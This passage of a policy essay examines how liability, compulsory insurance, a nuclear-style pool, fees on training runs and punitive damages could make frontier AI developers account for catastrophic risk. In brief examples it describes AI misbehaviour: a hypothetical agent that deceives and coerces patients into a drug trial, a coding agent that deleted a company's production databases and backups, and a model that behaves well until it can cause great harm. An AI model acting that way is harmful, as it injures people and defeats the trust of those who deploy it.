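### Compulsory insurance

A developer with few assets has little reason to buy enough insurance. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. A government could require developers to buy enough cover.

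Suppose the developer's insurance premium equals the insurer's expected payout. The table shows the developer's total cost under strict liability, including safety spending, the premium and the chance of losing its own $5 billion.

| Spending on safety | No insurance | $10bn policy | $50bn policy | $200bn policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $60m | $160m | $560m | $2.01bn |
| $50m | $75m | $125m | $325m | $1.05bn |
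| $200m | $205m | $215m | $255m | $400m |

With a $10 billion policy, the developer switches to the $50 million programme. With a $50 billion policy, it chooses the $200 million programme, even though that policy covers only a quarter of the disaster. A government could therefore greatly improve safety without requiring full cover, but most of the victims' losses would remain unpaid.

All of this assumes the insurer can tell the safety programmes apart. If it can't, compulsory insurance can make a dangerous activity less safe, because the insurer has to charge the same premium whichever programme the developer chooses, and a fully insured developer gains nothing by spending on safety. Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If better staff training won't lower the premium, the utility may not bother with it. Without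 insurance, it would at least have had its own $200 million at risk.

A government could instead let only companies with enough assets do the work. That wouldn't weaken their incentives, but it would shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but with such a low probability that the expected harm is only $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be able to run the plant, even if it doesn't have millions. For frontier AI, only a few giant companies could meet a requirement of $37.5 billion.

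Shavell also suggests making parent companies liable, and threatening managers with prison when the risk of losing the firm's assets isn't enough to make them careful. But criminal penalties are expensive to impose, and it would be hard to justify imprisoning a manager who took every known precaution.

### What insurers will cover

Nobody seems to sell AI developers a policy close to $10 billion. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". A $50 million policy would add at most $500,000 to the price of a 1% risk, too little to change the developer's choice in the example.

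Other industries can buy more insurance coverage. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. A $200 billion policy would need almost a third of the $638 billion of capital that Pielke counted for all the world's reinsurers.

Businesses that use AI may have some insurance for AI risks without knowing it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) explains that a self-driving car accident, for example, often falls under ordinary liability insurance.

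Insurers are starting to exclude AI harms from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as libel from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. A hospital with that exclusion could have no cover for a claim arising from a supplier's use of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that such exclusions are a step backwards and that it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

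Cyber insurers have moved the other way, and many now expressly cover security failures caused by AI. But the limits are low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and might pay nothing if there was no intruder. There was no intruder in April 2026, when a coding agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups using access the company had given it.

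Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. An Aon executive said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims all caused by one AI provider's error. Many houses rarely burn down at the same time, so an insurer can pay the few claims from everyone's premiums. But a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

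The small policies on sale may still help. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an outside audit, and they can make safeguards a condition of cover. This should help with frequent mistakes, as private insurance did with leaking fuel tanks. But measuring how often a model invents a drug dose does little to show whether its chance of causing a $200 billion disaster is 1% or 0.1%. Without knowing which, an insurer can't give the developer the right incentive to reduce that risk.

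### The nuclear model

Some people in the industry want the American government to stand behind AI developers' liabilities. Congress did something like this for nuclear power in 1957. At the time it was widely thought that utilities would not build reactors unless the law limited what they might owe. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the system pays for an accident:

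1. The operator of the plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that the market offers.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this adds $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge on the reactor owners can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

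In return for the cap, operators accept all liability to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. So far, no accident has used up the first layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million.

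After a larger accident, the money would come more slowly and could run out. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full contributions would take more than six years. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

Critics call the cap on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office valued the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, and estimated that it was probably less than 1% of the cost of new nuclear power. An older estimate, which Grist attributes to the Energy Information Administration, was much higher, at about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991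 dollars. Nobody can settle the amount without knowing how likely the worst accidents are. Supporters of the cap reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would from ordinary lawsuits.

For AI, the bigger drawback is that the pool gives each company little reason to be more careful. An operator that caused a $16 billion accident would owe the pool no more per reactor than the most careful operator. It would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason to be careful, but an AI developer might lose only one model. Suppose six AI developers formed a $15 billion pool with equal shares and owed nothing beyond it. After a disaster, victims would receive $15 billion instead of $5 billion, but the developer responsible would pay only $2.5 billion, half of what it would lose without the pool. That would give it even more reason to choose the $10 million safety programme.

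The pool would give each developer a reason to watch its rivals, because it would have to help pay for their disasters. The members could refuse to admit a reckless company, or charge it more. They could also use that power to keep out a competitor, so a regulator would have to check how they set the terms.

### A fee on training runs

The American government used to charge nuclear operators a fee for its guarantee. The fee depended only on how much power a plant could produce, and Trout (*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, 2024) points out that an operator couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout proposes that AI developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the chance that the model will cause a disaster too large to insure. The government would cover the loss if the disaster happened.

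If officials could estimate the risk perfectly, the fee would solve the problem in Ramakrishnan's example. The developer can already lose its own $5 billion, so the fee would equal the risk multiplied by the other $195 billion. That is $1.95 billion at a 1% risk and $195 million at a 0.1% risk. The developer's total expected costs would then equal the expected cost to society, so it would choose the $200 million safety programme.

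Trout would get the estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the chance of a disaster and predict how the others would answer. Experts would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10% of their colleagues to put the risk above 1%, and 30% do, those who gave that answer earn more. Under certain assumptions, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

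A developer would still want to make its model look safe, because a lower estimate could save it billions of dollars. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and fining developers that collude. This might produce honest answers, but they could all still be wrong. Estimates of the risk from dangerous flu research differed by a factor of about a thousand, and a fee for AI could be just as uncertain.

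Trout also recommends tying the fee to the amount of computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Computing power is easy to measure, but a fee based only on it would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fee. A developer could pay less by training a smaller model, but not by testing a large one more carefully. The survey would also have to cover each developer's safety measures, and the experts would need to know what those measures were.

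The money would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more when several of them supported the same one. Under the usual formula, if four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million in total, while a project that got $4 million from a single developer would receive nothing extra. The aim is to fund research that helps everyone but that no developer wants to pay for alone.

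The government couldn't compensate the victims of the worst disasters either, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. But this fee, like the one proposed for pathogen research, could still deter developers because they have to pay it before anything goes wrong.

### Charging for disasters through smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using the courts instead. If an AI system caused an accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the actual harm plus punitive damages for the disaster it had risked.

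In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI agent that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and can sue for their injuries. But an agent willing to deceive patients might have done something far worse, and the developer couldn't have been sure that it wouldn't.

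Suppose a disaster would cost *H* and has probability *p*, and a smaller accident that the developer could pay for has probability *q*. The expected harm from the disaster is *pH*. To make the developer expect to pay that amount, a court has to add this much in punitive damages to each smaller accident:

*pH / q*

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 0.001% chance of happening, the expected harm is $100 million. If the smaller accident has a 1% chance, the punitive damages are $10 billion. The developer then expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, which is $100 million.

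Weil's full formula also adjusts for how closely the risk of the smaller accident is tied to the risk of the disaster. Punitive damages are high if halving the chance of the accident would also halve the chance of the disaster, and low if doing so would barely affect the disaster's likelihood. Without this adjustment, a developer might concentrate on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the risk of disaster.

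The formula divides the victim's losses by all the compensable harm that the developer should have *expected* when it released the system. Weil suggests elsewhere in the piece that a court could instead use the total harm the system has *actually* done. That would be a mistake because, in the example, it would reduce the total punitive damages to $100 million, so the developer would expect to pay only $1 million for a $100 million risk.

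Even with the right formula, the developer might not be able to pay. If a smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening and would bring $10 billion in punitive damages, a company with $5 billion has an expected cost of at most $50 million, because it can't pay more than it has. The method works better when smaller accidents are more likely. At a 10% chance, the punitive damages would be $1 billion, which the company could pay. Insurance may not cover the shortfall, since some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurance against punitive damages.

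Jurors would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil expects experts for each side to disagree, but argues that jurors don't need to be precise as long as they aren't biased. Even unbiased juries, however, can leave a developer with limited assets paying too little. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and half of juries award $1 billion while half award $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $5 billion would pay only $3 billion on average. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk. That is true, but a regulator can make the estimate once and revise it, while each jury would have to start again.

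American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer wouldn't owe them. A legislature could change that rule but not the constitutional limit on the size of the award. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million of ordinary damages. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional.

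If the clinical trial did $50 million of harm, punitive damages of $10 billion would be 200 times the ordinary damages. Capping punitive damages at nine times the ordinary damages would limit them to $450 million. The developer would then pay an expected $4.5 million in punitive damages for a risk with an expected cost to everyone else of $100 million.

Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm. But that scheme was dishonest, and the greater harm was much more likely than one chance in 100,000. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Almost everyone at risk from an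 AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, so Weil's plan would probably need the Supreme Court to change its approach.

Weil's plan also depends on a smaller accident happening first and on someone being able to sue over it. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal looks like the right kind of warning, but it probably caused only financial loss, so there might be no successful claim to which a court could add punitive damages.

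Some disasters might come with no warning. A terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen on the first attempt, or a model might behave well until it could do enormous damage. If developers thought the worst disasters would happen this way, they would expect to pay nothing for them under Weil's plan. Trout's fee would still apply, because developers would have to pay it before training the model.

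## Can liability do the work of safety regulation?

Liability can replace safety rules when victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. It is a poor substitute when the worst outcome is a pandemic, and it can give developers a reason not to look for dangers. Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, would keep some direct rules.

### Four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making firms pay after an accident with setting rules before one. Four things decide which works better:

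- whether firms or officials know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for the harm
- whether victims would sue
- what each system costs to run

Liability has an advantage over regulation for frontier AI because developers understand their models much better than officials do. But officials may know more about what terrorists are trying to build. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a safety rule can make firms take more care when they underestimate a danger the regulator knows about. Liability relies on each developer's judgement of the risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the developers most eager to go ahead will be those that most underestimate it.

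Developers can pay for most ordinary injuries but not for a $200 billion disaster. Many victims would also never sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen with a model's help, for example, may never learn that AI was involved. Weil gives an example in which Meta releases an open-weight model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and start to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Even if this chain of events were known, no court would make Meta pay for those injuries.

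Courts could in theory make up for accidents that never lead to a successful lawsuit by raising damages in the cases that succeed. If victims can trace only 30% of accidents to the developer, a developer found liable for $100 million in harm should pay about $333 million. This works only if the court knows the percentage and the developer has the money.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect even firms that never cause an accident. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore suggests that tort law may suit very rare accidents better. This argument is weak for frontier AI, because inspectors would have only a handful of companies to visit and those companies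 couldn't pay for the rare accidents.

Liability works better for some engineered organisms than for others. It has worked fairly well for commercial crops, because the seed companies were rich and tests could identify their genes in the grain. It is poorly suited to dangerous pathogens by almost every criterion. A university can't pay for a pandemic, investigators may never find the source, and government laboratories are hard to sue. Officials also already know many of the right precautions, and an inspector could have found the bad drains at Pirbright or the expired disinfectant in Lanzhou before anything escaped.

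### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that a country forced to choose between tort law and regulation for frontier AI should probably choose regulation. They thought tort law could fill the gap until regulations were in place and support them afterwards. They doubted that courts could lead, because a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle, which gives judges few chances to explain what careful AI development involves. But they would keep tort law even under a strong regulator, partly because a company can lobby one agency more easily than it can influence courts in 50 states.

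That August, Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. A regulator can't require precautions without knowing which ones work, and nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models safe. A developer that expects to pay for harm will probably adopt any precaution that is clearly worth its cost, even without a rule. When a precaution's value is less clear, officials will make some rules too strict and others too lax.

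*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that liability doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is. Legislators who disagree may pass nothing, or a compromise that does little good. Under strict liability, a developer that thinks its model is safe can release it, but will pay if the model causes harm.

This is an advantage for harms of ordinary size, but it largely disappears for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. To address those, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Both require someone to estimate the risk. For the insurance, officials would have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous and how much cover each one requires, so Weil's central proposal needs a regulator too. Weil concedes that this is "a bit of a hybrid". Weil also accepts that open-weight releases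 may need direct regulation, and that developers may need both rules and government help to protect their models from foreign spies.

Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that they were emerging. He wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce their risks, with officials or independent experts checking that they do. Weil's main objection has little force against the duty to investigate, since a regulator doesn't need to know what the dangers are to order a developer to look for them.

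Ramakrishnan also points out that liability could make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company that expected pending lawsuits to bankrupt it might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### The case for less liability

Dean Ball thinks expansive liability could do great damage to the software industry. In an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that many American innovations, including rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media, developed with some protection from lawsuits. Software companies have had the most protection, because they disclaim responsibility in the terms that users accept. In the twentieth century, judges threw out similar disclaimers for physical products, mostly without legislation. Ball fears that they will also throw out the disclaimers for software, which has driven American growth for at least two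 decades.

Ball doesn't expect developers to keep their present protection and suggests they bargain for something better. They could accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or a firm limit on liability. Alternatively, an industry body could set best practices, and developers that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance.

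Ball's most original proposal is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. The developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less, because the hospital's risks are greater. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims.

Ball's contract-based plan could work well between a developer and its customers, but it works badly for strangers, who are the main concern in this debate. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for third parties, but a reader commenting on the essay objected that an injured bystander has not agreed to anything. Ball also accepts that the plan would not suit an accidental pandemic, and doubts that liability alone does much to prevent such disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

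The history is less one-sided than Ball suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that both tort law and regulation govern flying, driving and food production, and all three industries have kept growing.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, is more worried about who would write the rules. As Weil describes Frazier's case, liability laws that vary by state would slow innovation and hurt small developers most, since they can least afford to follow dozens of laws. Frazier also thinks it is too early to apply tort law while people are still working out what to expect of AI, and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise. He therefore supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI rules, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025.

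Weil replies that strict liability avoids the patchwork entirely, because developers have no list of precautions to check in each state. They only have to make their models safe enough to justify the risk of paying damages. Weil is right about precautions, but states could still differ on who pays, for which harms and up to what limit, as the bills in Illinois and New Jersey already do. A single federal liability law would answer that part of Frazier's objection, and Weil is open to one. A moratorium without a federal law would also remove the patchwork, but it would leave many victims without a remedy.

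### When records become evidence

A developer that studies its model's dangers creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use. The documents may show that the model caused the injury, or that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can order car and chemical companies to test their products and report what they find. Society also depends on AI developers to discover the risks, since most of the expertise is inside their companies.

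Strict liability seems to remove the need to prove that a developer knew about a danger, because the developer must pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues list strict liability as one possible reform.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would help only partly. Juries can still award punitive damages and more money for pain and suffering when they think a company behaved badly. Strict liability also makes evidence about causation more damaging to the developer, because a victim who proves causation has proved most of the case.

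Suppose a chatbot has worsened the delusions of 100 users and done $1 million of harm to each. An internal study by the developer would raise the number who could prove that the chatbot was responsible from 20 to 60. It would also let the developer fix the fault, which would otherwise injure another 100 people next year.

A strictly liable developer that avoids the study pays $20 million for this year's injuries and $20 million for next year's. If it does the study, it pays $60 million for this year's and nothing for next year's. Skipping the study saves it $20 million, although the study would prevent $100 million of harm. Under negligence, a developer that could show it had taken reasonable care would owe nothing either way, so it would have less to fear from the study. A careless developer would have more to fear, because the study might reveal its carelessness as well.

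The effect of strict liability on research therefore depends on timing. Before release, it gives the developer a good reason to find faults it can fix, and there are no past victims whose claims the findings could support. After people have been hurt, research into the cause can increase the developer's liability by helping victims prove their claims.

### What comes out in court

In the 1990s, some doctors' organisations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical injuries, even though the change would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, explain that the doctors feared for their reputations. Insurance pays the damages, but it can't repair a surgeon's reputation after a public finding of negligence.

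A negligence case is about what the defendant knew, what it could have done and how it compares with its competitors, while a strict liability case is mainly about whether the defendant caused the harm. Jacob and Shapira argue that negligence therefore gives customers, regulators and employees much more useful information, even when a case settles. The *Chicago Tribune* won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008 for exposing dangerous cribs and car seats, partly with testimony and documents from settled lawsuits.

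Jacob and Shapira think this can make negligence the better rule for a new technology. Their main example is a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. Early reports blamed the car, and Tesla's share price fell. Seven months later, federal investigators found no defect in the collision-avoidance system and reported that the driver had ignored repeated warnings. These findings gave buyers information about the car that they couldn't have gotten from the crash alone.

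But that information came from a regulator, not a lawsuit. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators lack the resources to investigate every accident. They also accept that the argument is weaker when potential victims can't use the information to protect themselves. For example, hospital patients can't avoid an attack by a hacker who uses a badly protected model, although customers might still leave the developer.

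Some information about developers' conduct would still come out under strict liability, because claimants seeking punitive damages would look for evidence of recklessness. Ramakrishnan thinks the same is true of his malfunction rule, which would let victims reach a jury without proving exactly what the developer did wrong. The families suing OpenAI already have good reason to look for evidence that it rushed its safety tests. Ramakrishnan also thinks it would be unfair to make injured people pay for a longer case just to inform everyone else.

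### Using both

Shavell's model shows why a government might want to combine a modest safety rule with liability. Suppose three developers have the same choice of precautions as before. Spending nothing leaves a 10% chance of an accident, spending $2 million leaves 4% and spending $5 million leaves 3%. An accident would do $20 million of harm at the first developer, $100 million at the second and $1.5 billion at the third. Each developer knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only the average and must set one rule for all three. Victims can trace 30% of accidents, and all three developers can pay.

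| Policy | Spending where harm is $20m | Spending where harm is $100m | Spending where harm is $1.5bn | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0 | $0 | $5m | $62m |
| A $5m safety rule alone | $5m | $5m | $5m | $63.6m |
| A $2m safety rule and strict liability | $2m | $2m | $5m | $58.8m |
| Ideal spending | $0 | $2m | $5m | $58m |

If the regulator has only a safety rule, it should require every developer to spend $5 million on safety, because the most dangerous developer would otherwise spend too little. If developers are also liable for harm, the regulator can require $2 million, and the most dangerous developer will spend more than that to reduce what it expects to pay in damages. But if that developer has less than $1 billion, it would spend only what the rule required, so the regulator would have to go back to requiring $5 million and liability would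 add nothing.

The example also shows a drawback of a full compliance defence, under which a developer that obeys the rules owes no damages. With a $2 million rule, all three developers would spend exactly $2 million, and the total cost would rise to $70.8 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly worry that such a defence would freeze safety practices while they are still primitive.

A partial defence would weaken the incentive to take precautions less than a full one. The law could spare a compliant developer punitive damages, or cap what it owes. In the example, any cap above $1 billion would still give the most dangerous developer a reason to spend $5 million. Developers would get some of the certainty that Ball wants and still have a reason to do more than the regulator requires.

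In American negligence law, breaking a safety law is strong evidence of carelessness, while obeying one helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Following industry practice doesn't guarantee one either. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat negligently equipped because it lacked a working radio, although many other tugs lacked one too. They argue that courts could likewise use voluntary AI standards to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

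Neither liability rule reliably encourages disclosure, so disclosure needs its own solution. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators require developers to investigate and record risks, and treat the records as evidence of care. The law could also keep some reports out of court. After an air accident in the United States, claimants suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let developers report near misses more freely while still giving injured people access to the facts.

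Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a tort case should pay extra if it failed to disclose the incident or never hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such experts. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they apply only after a victim has won. They might not have applied to OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach, which may not support a successful claim. A direct duty to report, enforced by fines, would not depend on a lawsuit.

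Independent audits could connect liability and regulation, because a regulator could use the same audit that an insurer requires before it sells a policy. Kierans and colleagues describe research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough safety records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. They conclude that openness would benefit AI developers too.

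That conclusion is too optimistic as a general rule. Good records help a careful company defend a negligence claim, but they are no defence to strict liability, and they hurt a company that found a danger and did not fix it. Nuclear operators also have to keep records whether or not they want to. Without a similar duty, the AI developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to order an audit, and developers that did order one could look for a lenient auditor. A regulator could address both problems by requiring audits and approving the auditors.

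### Competition from abroad

If American developers must pay for every harm their models cause and Chinese developers don't, American models will cost more and customers may switch to Chinese ones. The risk would remain, but victims would have nobody they could effectively sue. This objection is strongest for open-weight models, which an American business can download from a foreign developer that has no assets in the United States.

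How much foreign competition undermines strict liability depends on how many customers switch. If a developer cancels a release that carries $4 million of expected harm, and an equally risky foreign model takes a quarter of its customers, expected harm still falls by roughly $3 million. If the foreign model takes all of them, the profits move abroad and expected harm stays the same.

A developer that moves its headquarters abroad but still sells to Americans can face claims in American courts, though collecting damages from it is harder. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. Without a treaty, a country could require foreign developers to hold financial security before they sell there, and make local deployers pay when the developer can't be reached, but neither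 measure would stop a criminal from downloading a foreign model's weights.

Domestic safety rules have the same weakness, so foreign competition is not a reason to prefer regulation to liability. It is a reason to seek international agreement on either one, as OECD members did on pollution costs in 1972.
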